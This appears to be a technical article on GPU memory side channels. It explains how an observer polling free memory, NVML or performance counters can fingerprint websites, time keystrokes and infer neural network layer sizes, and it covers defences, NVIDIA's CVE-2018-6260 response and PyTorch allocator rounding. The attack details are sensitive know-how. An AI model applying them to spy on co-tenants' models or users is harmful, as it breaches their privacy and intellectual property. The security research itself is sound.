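# Inferring neural network layers from GPU memory allocation and footprint

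## How a network's layers determine its GPU memory use, and who can read it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and most large neural networks run on one. To run a network, a program must first reserve GPU memory for the network's numbers, and the sizes of the network's layers determine how much it needs. The GPU's driver, the system software that allocates this memory, records how much is in use, and ordinary monitoring tools display that record. A person with no access to the model file may therefore learn something about the model by watching its memory use. Security researchers call this kind of indirect information source a side channel.

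How much an observer learns about a network depends on how detailed the record of memory use is and on the observer's position relative to the victim, the program that runs the network. A single reading of total memory use gives only one number, while a network may have a hundred layers with several dimensions each. A record of every memory request contains much more information.

A network's architecture is the types, sizes and order of its layers. Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, point out that developers regard it as intellectual property, and that knowing it strengthens other attacks. These include membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, and adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. An attacker usually prepares the altered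 image on a substitute network, and the image is more likely to fool the victim network if the two share a design. In their test on DenseNet, an image classifier, the adversarial method DeepFool cut accuracy from 83% to 51% when the attacker assumed the wrong design, and to 28% when the attacker knew the right family but none of the layer sizes. The test covered only one victim model, but it shows that even a coarse leak has some value. If a network's design is already public, the attacker only has to identify which network is running.

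### What fills the memory

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers with its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and passes on the results, called activations. Activations are recomputed for every input, while weights stay the same. Both take up memory, at $b$ bytes per number, where $b$ is 4 for the common 32-bit format, 2 for 16-bit formats and 1 for 8-bit formats.

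In a dense layer every input feeds every output. With $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs, its parameters take

$$b\,(n_{in}\,n_{out} + n_{out})$$

bytes. The product counts one weight for each pair of input and output, and the second term counts the biases, one constant added to each output.

A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, slides small filters across an image. Suppose each filter is $k_h$ by $k_w$ pixels, the image has $c_{in}$ channels (three for red, green and blue), and the layer has $c_{out}$ filters. The parameters then take

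$$b\,(k_h\,k_w\,c_{in}\,c_{out} + c_{out})$$

bytes, without the last term if the designer has left out the biases. The height and width of the image do not occur here. They enter through the activations, which for a batch of $N$ images take $b\,N\,c_{out}\,h_{out}\,w_{out}$ bytes, where $h_{out}$ and $w_{out}$ are the height and width of the layer's output. The stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step, affects only this second quantity. An observer who knew the size of every weight tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers) would still not know the strides.

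A convolutional layer with 128 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels over 64 channels, has 73,856 parameters, which take about 0.3 MB as 32-bit numbers. If its output is 56 by 56 pixels, its activations at the same precision take 1.6 MB for a single image and 51 MB for a batch of 32. Activations therefore take up nearly all of this layer's memory, while a dense layer with thousands of inputs and outputs tends to use most of its memory for parameters.

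A program that only runs a finished network (inference) can give up a layer's activations once later layers have used them. Its peak use is then roughly the weights, plus the largest set of activations alive at one time, plus scratch space for the calculations. Training needs more, for three reasons. The program computes a gradient for each parameter, the direction in which to adjust it, which adds another $bP$ bytes for a network of $P$ parameters. The optimiser, the rule that makes the adjustments, may keep numbers of its own: none for plain gradient descent, one per parameter with momentum, two with the popular optimiser Adam. And because training works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, the program has to hold on to activations from the whole forward pass, unless it discards some and computes them again later. With everything in 32-bit numbers and Adam as the optimiser,

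$$M_{train} \approx 16P + N\sum_{l} a_l$$

where $a_l$ is the number of bytes that layer $l$ must keep for each input. The example layer comes to 1.2 MB for parameters, gradients and optimiser state together, against the same 51 MB of activations. Whoever watches this layer train sees the batch size far more plainly than the choice of optimiser.

Language models add a further item. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the program stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. This key-value cache takes

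$$2\,b\,L\,h\,d\,T$$

bytes for a sequence of $T$ tokens, in a model with $L$ layers, $h$ key-value heads per layer and $d$ numbers per head. With 32 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit storage, each token costs 128 KiB, and 8,192 tokens cost exactly 1 GiB. The growth per token gives the product $L\,h\,d$ to anyone who can see it and knows $b$, though a server that reserves the whole cache at start-up shows no growth at all.

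### From a tensor request to GPU memory

Programmers usually allocate GPU memory indirectly, by creating tensors in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. For a tensor of 1,000 by 4,096 numbers of 4 bytes each, the framework calculates a size of 16,384,000 bytes and requests that much from its own allocator. If the allocator already holds a free block that is large enough, it returns that block without calling the driver. Otherwise it requests memory from the driver through a call such as cudaMalloc in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform. The driver then reserves the memory and returns its address. The driver's record of memory in use changes only in this second case.

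The same goes for releases. When a program deletes a tensor, PyTorch keeps the memory for later use. Other applications can't use the unused blocks, and nvidia-smi doesn't show them as free, until the program calls empty_cache. CUDA has a similar layer. NVIDIA's *Stream-Ordered Memory Allocator* describes the memory pools that cudaMallocAsync draws from. Because of pooling and rounding, an observer at the driver level sees fewer and coarser events than the network's code generates.

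A program's footprint is the total GPU memory it holds at a given moment, and its allocation trace is the sequence of sizes and times at which it takes and releases memory. The footprint always includes some memory unrelated to the network, because every process that uses CUDA needs a context, which is the driver's working state for that process. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *CudaMemGetInfo() not reporting the actual gpu memory stats* reported that the context took about 0.5 GB. According to the reply, the size varies with the GPU, the operating system and the versions of CUDA and the driver, and the respondent knew of no way to calculate it in advance. An observer who wants to subtract it has to measure it on a similar machine. The error from ignoring the context is trivial for a large language model, but for a small image classifier the context can be several times larger than the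 weights.

When a program uses CUDA's managed memory, its memory requests do not determine its GPU footprint, because the driver may move data between the GPU and the computer's main memory. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Management*, on suitable systems a managed allocation may take up no physical memory until the program first accesses it, and the driver may later evict it to make room for something else.

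### What the readouts return

Memory evidence comes in three kinds: the total free memory on a GPU, the memory held by each process, and the individual allocation calls. Here, a memory readout is any interface that reports GPU memory use.

The simplest way to read a GPU's memory use is cudaMemGetInfo, which any CUDA program can call and which has a driver-level counterpart, cuMemGetInfo. It returns the device's free and total memory. NVIDIA cautions that when several tenants share a GPU, the free figure may already be out of date when it is returned, because another process may have allocated or freed memory in the meantime. This means the figure reflects other tenants' allocations as well as the caller's own, which makes it useful to an observer. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory.mem_get_info* returns the same two numbers in one line of Python.

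A single reading of free memory is of little use because it doesn't show what is using the rest. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) built an approximate allocation trace by having a spy program query free memory repeatedly. Each change gave them the time and size of an allocation or release by the victim. The approximation fails when two changes fall between queries, because they merge into one, or when a third program is also allocating memory.

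Monitoring software can read a GPU's memory use through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), whose basic memory query returns free, total and used bytes. In NVIDIA's *nvmlMemory_t Struct Reference* (2025), "used" includes memory that the driver reserves for bookkeeping, whereas the newer version in NVIDIA's *nvmlMemory_v2_t Struct Reference* lists reserved memory separately. Two observers using different versions can therefore get different "used" figures for the same GPU at the same moment. NVIDIA's *nvmlProcessInfo_t Struct Reference* (2026) also defines a record that pairs a process's ID with the bytes of GPU memory it uses, so an observer can tell which program a change belongs to.

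Most people encounter NVML through the command nvidia-smi. According to NVIDIA's manual page, it lists each GPU's total, reserved, used and free memory, then the name and memory use of each process on the GPU. Users can have the command repeat, every five seconds by default or at an interval they set in milliseconds. How much of the process list an ordinary user sees depends on the machine's permissions and isolation. The command also reports memory utilisation, which NVIDIA defines as the percentage of time during which the GPU was reading or writing its memory. This figure is easy to mistake for the footprint, but it can stay near zero even when a program has filled the memory.

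These readouts do not always agree. In the forum thread *cudaMemGetInfo Vs nvmlDeviceGetMemoryInfo*, a Windows user had two identical GPUs, only one of which drove a display. cudaMemGetInfo reported the same free memory for both, while NVML showed a difference. The reply attributed this to Windows' display driver model, WDDM, which manages GPU memory as virtual memory and can commit more than physically exists. Under WDDM, nvidia-smi also cannot report memory use for individual processes. NVIDIA warns that on systems where the operating system manages GPU memory instead of the driver, pages typically stay allocated after a process ends, so a reading may include memory from programs that are no longer running.

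Developers record the third kind of evidence, the calls themselves, with a profiler, a tool that logs what a program does as it runs. NVIDIA's profiler is Nsight Systems. Its memory chart can differ from every readout above. In *Nsight system showing more memory than reality*, jose.perez.cano reports that the chart showed 18 GB although the GPU had committed only 10 GB. The program had used a 10 GB memory pool, and the chart had counted another 8 GB on top of it. A respondent explained that Nsight Systems draws its memory charts from the recorded CUDA calls. A record of calls is the most detailed of the three kinds of evidence, but adding up its entries may not give the footprint. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the observer normally has to control the victim's process to record it.

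### Where the observer sits

Four positions cover the cases that matter, and they differ in which readouts reach the victim's GPU.

- *A process in the same operating system or guest.* A guest is the system inside a virtual machine. The observer runs a program next to the victim's, typically with an ordinary user's rights, and can call the readouts above. Patwari and colleagues work from this position on small NVIDIA Jetson boards, where processor and GPU share one main memory, so that the general memory figure reflects the network too.
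- *Another tenant on the same GPU.* Two customers may share one GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets the work of several processes run at the same time; Naghibijouybari and colleagues assume this arrangement for their attack on a neural network. The operator may instead divide the GPU by Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each partition its own memory and compute units. With MIG on, NVIDIA's tool lists memory by partition, so a figure for one partition need not move when a neighbour allocates.
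- *A tenant on another GPU of the same server.* If both tenants work in one operating system, nvidia-smi covers all the GPUs by default and the distance between them hardly matters. If each has a virtual machine with its own GPU, the observer has no readout for the victim's. What remains is the hardware they share, such as the links between GPUs, and the delays that one tenant's traffic causes another.
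- *The host.* This is the machine's operator, with its operating system, its management tools and its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. On a plain server the host runs the driver and can read everything. When it hands a whole GPU to a guest, the driver runs inside the guest, and the host's own copy of nvidia-smi loses sight of that GPU. An ordinary host can still inspect the guest's memory. GPU confidential computing, an NVIDIA mode for protecting a guest and its GPU from the operator, is meant to stop that.

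A co-resident process is any program without special privileges that shares the victim's GPU or server, whatever position it occupies other than the host.

### Fingerprinting, size estimation and reconstruction

In fingerprinting, an observer collects memory evidence from a number of known models beforehand, then picks the one that best matches the victim's. If the match is ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier with 50 layers, the observer can look up every layer size in the published design, without having inferred any of them from memory. The candidates can also be architecture families, which are groups of networks built on one design, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Patwari and colleagues set up their attack this way and distinguish it from reverse-engineering. A fingerprinting accuracy means little without the number of candidates, and a network that isn't among them gets the label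 of whichever one it resembles, unless the method allows for "none of these".

An observer can estimate a language model's size from how much free memory falls as it loads. Dividing a 16 GB drop by the bytes per parameter gives 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, 4 billion at 32 bits or 16 billion at 8 bits. Memory used for the context and any reserved cache pushes the estimate up. Even an exact parameter count does not reveal the layers, because many different designs have the same count.

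Reconstruction recovers the layer types and sizes of a network that is not on any list of known networks. Whether memory evidence can support it depends almost entirely on how finely the evidence is divided. A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, stored in 32-bit numbers, takes 16,388,000 bytes. An observer who learns only this total can divide it by 4 to get 4,097,000 parameters, but 63 pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy $n_{out}(n_{in}+1) = 4{,}097{,}000$. If the observer instead sees separate requests for the weights and the biases, which PyTorch stores separately, the 4,000-byte request gives 1,000 outputs, and the 16,384,000-byte request then gives 4,096 inputs. In a plain chain of dense layers, the observer can check these sizes against the neighbouring layers, because the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

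This calculation assumes exact sizes, a known number format and a known layer type. It also can't identify the function applied to each layer's result or the order in which the layers connect, because networks that differ in these ways can have identical weight tensors and so request exactly the same amounts of memory for them.

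## Rendered Insecure (2018): memory readouts for websites, performance counters for a neural network

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari and colleagues polled free GPU memory to learn which website a person had opened and when that person pressed a key. Their separate attack on a neural network used performance counters instead of free memory. These counters are hardware counts of events such as cache misses and memory reads, and they revealed one number, the width of the network's input layer.

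Some of the published wording makes this confusion more likely. In their introduction, Naghibijouybari and colleagues write that a spy can "reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy". Ober (2018), writing for the university's press office in *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, described an attacker who extracts the victim's "secret neural network structure". Both texts name performance counters as the source, but a reader who remembers only the headline and the memory traces will wrongly conclude that the network structure came from those traces.

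In every attack, the spy was a program running on the victim's machine with an ordinary user's rights. The team confirmed the leaks on three NVIDIA GPUs from different generations but reported results only for a GeForce GTX 745, a desktop card, under Linux.

### Websites and keystrokes from free memory

A browser that draws pages with the GPU reserves GPU memory for the objects on the page. The spy program queried the amount of free memory every 60 microseconds. It could use either cudaMemGetInfo or an extension to OpenGL, a graphics interface normally installed on desktop machines. Most allocations were 128 KB, the smallest size. Google's front page produced around 50 allocations and Amazon's more than 100, and the pattern stayed much the same each time the browser loaded a given page.

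Naghibijouybari and colleagues loaded the front pages of 200 popular websites ten times each. They first tried comparing whole traces by dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences until they line up as well as possible, but this was slow and less accurate than their next method, which reduced each trace to 37 features. One feature was the number of allocations, and the rest were simple statistics on the allocation sizes, such as the mean, maximum, slope and skew (how lopsided the values are), calculated separately for different stretches of the trace. They trained three kinds of classifier on these features and tested them only on held-out traces.

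The best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its precision, the share of traces given a site's label that came from that site, was 90.4% averaged over the sites. Its recall, the share of a site's traces that received the right label, was 90.0%. Guessing among 200 sites would be right 0.5% of the time, so the memory readout carried a lot of information about the page.

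The team got this result with GPU rasterisation switched on, so that the GPU itself turned shapes and text into pixels. Chrome left this setting off by default, and most people did not use it. With the default settings, precision fell to 59%. In that mode the CPU draws the page and the GPU receives finished tiles of equal size, which probably made the pages harder to tell apart by their memory allocations.

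The size of the browser window also mattered, but the conference paper and the later journal version report different results. In 2018 the team trained the classifier on full-screen pages and tested it on two smaller windows, where it still reached 82% and 63%. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, repeated the test with seven window sizes and 100 sites, and precision dropped below 10%. They don't explain the difference. To fix the problem, they used one classifier to estimate the window size from the trace and a second, trained at that size, to identify the website. This brought precision back to between 92% and 94% at every size they tried.

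Fingerprinting neural networks from memory is likely to run into the same problem. A network's activations grow with the batch size, just as a page's images grow with the window, so traces recorded at one batch size may match the same network poorly at another. The journal version's two-step method might also work for networks if the observer has measured each one at each likely batch size.

The keystroke attack used the same readout. On Facebook's login page, the browser redrew the password box about every 600 milliseconds, presumably because of the blinking cursor, and each redraw took 1,024 KB of GPU memory. The browser also redrew the box immediately when the user typed a character, so an early allocation marked a keystroke. If a normal redraw came 600 milliseconds after one keystroke and an early redraw came 200 milliseconds after that, the two keystrokes were 800 milliseconds apart.

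After the team subtracted a constant delay of about 10 milliseconds, the measured intervals across 250 key presses differed from the true ones with a standard deviation of 3.1%, or about 6 milliseconds. An attacker can therefore learn the password's length and typing rhythm. Ober overstates the result by saying that the team "extracted user passwords". The team did not recover a password, but relied on earlier research to argue that such timings help an attacker guess the characters.

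The memory trace also separated activities within a website, such as signing in and opening an account at Bank of America, with 94.8% precision. This is an easier task because there were far fewer possible activities than websites.

### The input layer from performance counters

In the attack on a neural network, the spy and the victim were both CUDA programs sharing one GPU through the Multi-Process Service. The victim was the back-propagation program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. Back-propagation is the backward pass that computes the gradients in training. "Rendered Insecure" varied the number of neurons in the input layer and tested whether the spy could infer that number.

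The spy could read performance counts only for its own kernels, which are the functions that the GPU runs across many threads at once. The attack was possible because the spy and the victim compete for the same hardware, and this contention changes the spy's counts.

Suppose the spy has loaded some of its data into a cache, a small fast memory on the chip. When the victim reads its weights, the hardware evicts part of the spy's data to make room. The next time the spy reads that data, the GPU has to fetch it from slower memory, which adds a cache miss and a memory read to the spy's counters. Similarly, if the victim is using an arithmetic unit that the spy needs, the spy's instruction waits and the spy's stall count goes up. A wider input layer gives the victim more weights to read and more multiplications to perform, which changes both the strength of the interference and its pattern over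 time.

To catch as much of this as possible, the team placed at least one group of the spy's threads on every streaming multiprocessor, a unit containing some of the GPU's cores and their nearest caches. Different threads used different parts of the cache and different arithmetic units. On an ordinary processor, an attacker can often work out which cache location a victim used. Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered that close to impossible on a GPU, because its caches are small and any of thousands of threads may have caused a given miss, so they used total counts for each of the spy's kernels instead.

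The spy launched its kernels one after another while the victim ran, and recorded a set of counter values at the end of each. Across 100 kernels, this produced a time series for every counter. The team summarised each series with much the same statistics as before and trained the same three kinds of classifier. They ran the victim with input layers of 64 to 65,536 neurons and collected ten samples for each size.

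The best classifier labelled each sample according to the three most similar samples in its training data. Its precision was 88.6%, its recall was 86.3%, and its F-measure, which combines the two, was 86.6%. The most useful counter was the number of writes to GPU memory. Counts of memory reads, cache traffic, cache misses and stalls were also useful.

"Rendered Insecure" does not give the number of sizes tested, which makes these scores hard to judge. If each size was double the one before, there were eleven, and guessing would succeed about 9% of the time. The classifier also chose among sizes it had seen in training, so the method is closer to fingerprinting than to reconstruction.

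Input size is one of a network's less secret dimensions. Anybody who sends inputs to the network must know it, and a co-tenant who doesn't know it can often guess it from the kind of data. The experiment did not recover the number of layers, their types or the widths of the hidden layers, and the victim was one small benchmark program. In the journal version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say they believe the same principles would extend to arbitrary models, but they did not test this.

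The journal version also doesn't apply the memory readout to a neural network. Its neural-network figures are identical to those from 2018, and it adds a ranking of the counters by how much information each contributes. Neither version explains why the team left memory out. One likely reason is that a simple training program reserves its memory once and then computes for a long time, so free memory changes only a few times while the counters keep changing.

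A rough calculation suggests that the memory readout would have worked for some of the input layer widths. If the input layer feeds a hidden layer of 16 neurons and the program stores 32-bit numbers, the weights between them take about 4 KB for 64 inputs and about 4 MB for 65,536. A spy program that detects changes in steps of 128 KB would miss the 4 KB but detect the 4 MB. The hidden layer's size is an assumption, however, and CUDA programs may round their allocations differently from a browser.

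The journal version extends the counter attack to GPUs running without the Multi-Process Service. Two programs then take turns on the GPU, which must switch context (save one program's state and load the other's) each time. Naghibijouybari and colleagues ran many very short spy kernels between the kernels of the victim, a machine-learning program. They found that the victim's parameters still affected the spy's counters, because a spy kernel that follows a victim kernel starts with a disturbed cache. They report no accuracy for this case.

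According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker in *Leaky DNN* (2020) shares a GPU with the victim and uses the delays caused by context switches to infer the network's structure. The attacker can infer the types of layers, their order and some of their hyperparameters, which are settings that the designer chooses. This reveals far more of the network than an input width does, and comes much closer to reconstructing it. But the attack relies on contention between programs, so it doesn't show what an observer could learn from the amount of memory in use.

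The website experiments provide the only direct comparison between memory readouts and performance counters. Naghibijouybari and colleagues also used a CUDA spy to identify the same number of websites from performance counters, with 93.0% precision. With the browser's default settings, the allocations were less distinctive and free memory gave only 59%, but the counters still gave about 91%. They kept working because the GPU has to read the finished images from memory even when the CPU draws the page, and this traffic disturbs the spy's caches.

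### Limiting how often and how precisely a program can read memory

An operator could stop both kinds of attack by removing access to the free-memory readout and the performance counters. Naghibijouybari and colleagues did not recommend this, because legitimate programs use both to tune their performance. Instead, they tested two restrictions that weaken the memory readout, using 50 websites. They retrained the classifier under each restriction, so the results allow for an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

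The first restriction limits how often a program may query free memory. Even when the rate was cut from about 16,000 queries a second to two, precision was still around 40%, compared with 2% for guessing among 50 sites. A handful of readings during a page load is evidently enough to tell many pages apart.

Rounding worked better. The interface reports memory in coarse steps, which hides small allocations and the exact sizes of larger ones. Precision fell to about 7% with steps of 8,192 KB, or 64 times the usual allocation, and to almost 4% with steps of 4,096 KB and a limit on the query rate.

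Of the attacks, the team tested the restrictions only against website fingerprinting. They expected a similar effect on the others and thought comparable limits would work for performance counters, but they measured neither. Their only other test used a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass a message that the system is supposed to prevent. One program allocates memory to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0, while the other checks how much memory is free. Without restrictions, the channel carried about 4,000 bits a second. A limit of 1,000 queries a second cut this to about 910 bits a second, and a limit of two queries a second cut it to 2 bits a second.

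The website figures may not carry over to large neural networks. Web pages were easy to hide because their allocations were small and brief. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 32 MB of weights in a 16-bit format, which is four full steps of 8,192 KB. For a language model that takes up 16 GB, rounding to the same step changes the total by at most 0.05%. Limiting the query rate does even less to hide the total, because a server may keep its model in memory for hours and the observer needs only one reading before it loads and one after. A rate limit could still hide the sizes of individual layers, because a slow observer would see only their sum if the program allocates them in quick succession.

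Rounding should be more effective for small image networks. The convolutional layer with 128 filters described earlier has only 0.3 MB of weights, which would often not change a readout with steps of 8,192 KB. Its activations for a batch of 32 images take up 51 MB and would still show.

### NVIDIA's restriction of performance counters

The team reported its findings to NVIDIA before publication. In its notice on the paper, NVIDIA assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2018-6260 and described it as a side channel through the GPU performance counters, open only to someone with local access to the machine. NVIDIA rated its severity at 2.2 out of 10, or low, because it judged that the attack is difficult, needs some action by the victim and reveals limited information. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score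 of 5.5, or medium, for the same flaw.

NVIDIA first made the restriction optional, adding a setting in *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 410.93* that let an administrator reserve the counters for administrators. It then released updated drivers for all its main product lines, but warned in its *Security Bulletin* (2019) that fixing this flaw also required administrators to take further steps to restrict the counters. Later documentation describes the restriction as the driver's default. According to NVIDIA, it affects ordinary users from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows.

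On a machine with these defaults, the 2018 spy could not read its own counters, and the attack on the input layer would fail at the first step. Administrators can lift the restriction, and developers often want them to, because tools for finding slow code depend on the counters. In *Chapter 9. Known Issues*, NVIDIA tells administrators that they may accept the security risk and open the counters to other users. The cloud provider Crusoe publishes instructions for doing so in Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, which was updated in March 2026 and still describes restricted access as the default. Whether a counter attack is possible on a shared machine therefore depends on how its administrator has set it up.

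Newer NVIDIA drivers, from the R610 series on, let a Linux administrator grant particular users or groups access to the counters for their own work, to counters for the whole device, or to hardware tracing, which records events as they happen. Each permission applies to every GPU the user can already access, so an administrator can't grant it for only some of them. Inside a container, a user can read the counters only if the administrator has opened them on the host or started the container with extra privileges.

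The notice, the bulletin and the current instructions deal with counters and tracing, and none of the new permissions governs cudaMemGetInfo or the other ways of reading free memory. The documents on the flaw also do not include query rate limits or rounding, the defences that the team had tested. After the update, an ordinary program that shares a GPU's driver with a victim could therefore keep polling free memory, much as the website spy had done.

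## What allocation sizes reveal, and what framework allocators conceal

An observer who polls free memory learns about a network only from the memory requests that the victim's software makes to the driver. If the software requests each tensor's exact size separately, the observer can work out the width of every layer in a simple network. PyTorch rounds and merges its requests, which hides most of this information. TensorFlow by default takes nearly all of the GPU's memory at the start, so the free-memory reading is much the same for every network that fits.

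A small network illustrates the difference. The figures are calculated from the software's documented behaviour, not measured in an experiment. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, and 10 outputs. All its layers are dense, and it uses 32-bit numbers. It could classify handwritten digits, with one input for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image. Its 535,818 parameters take up 2,143,272 bytes.

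### One visible request per tensor

| Tensor | Numbers | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights | 784 × 512 | 1,605,632 |
| Layer 1 bias | 512 | 2,048 |
| Layer 2 weights | 512 × 256 | 524,288 |
| Layer 2 bias | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layer 3 weights | 256 × 10 | 10,240 |
| Layer 3 bias | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the observer sees all six requests in this order. The 2,048-byte bias contains 512 numbers, so layer 1 has 512 outputs. Its weight matrix contains 401,408 numbers, and dividing by 512 gives 784 inputs. The same two steps give the widths of the other layers.

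The observer doesn't need to know the number format either. Dividing the bytes of a layer's weights by the bytes of its bias gives the number of inputs in any format, because the bytes per number cancel out. For layer 2, this is 524,288 / 1,024 = 512 inputs. Layer 1 must therefore have 512 outputs, and since its bias takes 2,048 bytes, each number takes 4 bytes. If the numbers were 16 bits long, layer 1 would have 1,024 outputs, which wouldn't match layer 2's 512 inputs.

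Some designers leave out the biases, which makes the problem harder. There are 42 ordered pairs of whole numbers whose product is 401,408, so layer 1 could have 42 shapes. Layer 2 could have 18 and layer 3 could have 20. If the layers' shapes were independent, that would allow 15,120 networks.

But each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. If the first hidden layer has $w$ neurons, the four widths must be

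$$\frac{401{,}408}{w},\quad w,\quad \frac{131{,}072}{w},\quad \frac{2{,}560\,w}{131{,}072}$$

and all four are whole numbers for only six values of $w$: the powers of two from 256 to 8,192. The candidates include the true network, 784–512–256–10, as well as 392–1024–128–20 and 196–2048–64–40. Knowing any one width settles the matter. An observer who knows that the network sorts images into ten classes is left with a single candidate. Guessing that the input is a square image helps less, because 196 and 49, which also occur among the six input widths, are squares just as 784 is.

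This assumes the layers are dense. The sizes in the first two rows of the table would also fit a convolutional layer with 512 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels over 16 channels. Activation sizes could distinguish the two cases. For one input, the dense layer outputs 512 numbers (2,048 bytes), while the convolutional layer outputs 512 numbers for each filter position.

Exact sizes like these normally require a log of the allocation calls. An observer who only polls free memory is unlikely to get them, even from software that makes one request per tensor, because the driver may also round sizes. According to the documentation of vLLM, an open-source server for language models, AMD's GPU software counts each allocation as at least 2 MiB on some GPUs (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Every tensor in the example is smaller than that, so on those GPUs the observer would see six equal steps and could count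 the tensors but not determine their sizes.

### PyTorch's rounding and merging

*A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator* (DeVito, 2022) explains that the allocator rounds each tensor's size up to a multiple of 512 bytes, and rounds again whenever it has to request memory from the driver.

Rounding to 512 bytes hides almost nothing in the example. Five of the six tensors are already multiples of 512 bytes, and only the last bias grows, from 40 bytes to 512. A 512-byte bias could belong to a layer with anywhere from 1 to 128 outputs, but the observer can still infer from the weights that this layer has 10. The layer has 256 inputs and its weights take 10,240 bytes, whereas 9 outputs would take 9,216 bytes and 11 would take 11,264.

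Rounding driver requests hides far more. PyTorch obtains memory from the driver in segments and cuts them into blocks for tensors. According to *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (Yang, 2026), tensors of up to 1 MiB go into 2 MiB segments, and those between 1 and 10 MiB go into 20 MiB segments. For a tensor of 10 MiB or more, the allocator requests a segment of the tensor's size, rounded up to a multiple of 2 MiB.

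In the example, the weights of layer 1 take 1.53 MiB, so PyTorch requests a 20 MiB segment for them. It then requests a 2 MiB segment for the layer's bias, and the other four tensors fit into the same segment. The driver receives two requests that add up to 22 MiB, almost eleven times the size of the parameters. Yang gives the same total for a test with a 2 MiB tensor and a 0.5 MiB tensor.

Many networks produce these same two requests. With everything else unchanged, the first hidden layer can have any width from 335 to 3,343 neurons. A narrower layer's weights would fit into the 2 MiB segment, and a wider layer's would need a segment of their own. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons has three and a half times as many parameters as the example and also shows as 22 MiB. The designer could also add five more layers, each with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, without causing another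 request. The readout therefore doesn't reveal the number of layers or their widths.

Logs of real driver calls show the same behaviour. In *Understanding the difference between the caching behavior of cuda caching allocator*, youkaichao intercepted PyTorch's calls while creating and deleting tensors. PyTorch requested 2 MiB for a 60 KiB tensor. It made no call when that tensor was deleted or when a 70 KiB tensor was created afterwards, because it still held the 2 MiB. When youkaichao used a custom allocator without caching, the driver received requests for exactly 61,440 and 71,680 bytes, and a release each time a tensor was deleted. Developers can also turn caching off for debugging, which exposes tensor sizes in the same way, but caching is on by default.

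nvidia-smi also counts the CUDA context, which would be much larger than even the 22 MiB. In the forum thread *Tensor Creation uses 0.5 MB of GPU memory?*, a user created a tensor containing a single 4-byte number. PyTorch reported 512 bytes allocated and 2 MiB reserved, while nvidia-smi showed around 1 GB.

Running the network may not change the readout. The activations for a single image take up only a few kilobytes and fit in the free space of the 2 MiB segment. PyTorch also reserves a workspace for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, this workspace is 8,320 KiB by default. That is about four times the size of the network's parameters, but it would fit in the unused part of the 20 MiB segment.

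Training with Adam would quadruple the memory needed for the parameters, because it also stores gradients and optimiser state. The tensors in the 2 MiB segment would then total 2,152,448 bytes, slightly over its capacity, so PyTorch would have to request another segment. With plain gradient descent or momentum, the tensors would still fit in the original one. This difference depends on this network's size, and an observer could easily mistake the extra 2 MiB for a larger batch or another layer.

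### Larger tensors and the order of allocations

PyTorch hides less about large networks. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 in a 16-bit format, a plausible size for a language model, takes exactly 112 MiB, and PyTorch requests a separate segment of that size. An observer who sees the request knows that the tensor takes more than 110 MiB and at most 112 MiB. If the observer also knows the 4,096 inputs and the number format, 256 output widths are possible, from 14,081 to 14,336. Designers tend to choose round numbers, and 14,336 is the only multiple of 256 in that range.

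The observer has to detect the request separately from the ones before and after it. It has time to do this if the program copies each matrix to the GPU before requesting memory for the next. At 32 GB per second, copying 112 MiB takes nearly 4 milliseconds, long enough for about 60 readings at the spy program's rate in "Rendered Insecure". A program that requests memory for all its tensors first and fills them later leaves much shorter gaps between requests.

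PyTorch's expandable segments option, which is off by default, makes large tensors harder to measure. When it is on, the allocator keeps one growing segment for large tensors and adds memory to it in 20 MiB pages. The 112 MiB matrix would need five or six new pages, depending on how much space was left over. Because the pages are all the same size, the observer has to use timing to work out which ones were added for the same tensor, and can still only determine the tensor's size to within about 20 MiB.

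The footprint also depends on what the program did earlier. Yang describes a program that creates eight tensors of 16 MiB, deletes them, and then creates four of 32 MiB. With default settings, PyTorch then holds 256 MiB, because it can't join the old 16 MiB segments to make room for a larger tensor. If the program creates the same tensors in the reverse order, PyTorch can split each 32 MiB segment between two of the smaller tensors, and the total stays at 128 MiB.

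Changes in the memory footprint of a long-running PyTorch program can still be informative. The allocator keeps memory for reuse, so the footprint usually rises only when the program needs more than the free blocks can supply, as with a larger batch. According to PyTorch, increasing the batch size from $N$ to $N+1$ can force the allocator to request slightly larger segments repeatedly as the data passes through the layers, possibly more than 50 times in a deep model. An observer who detected these requests might get a rough count of the layers with large outputs.

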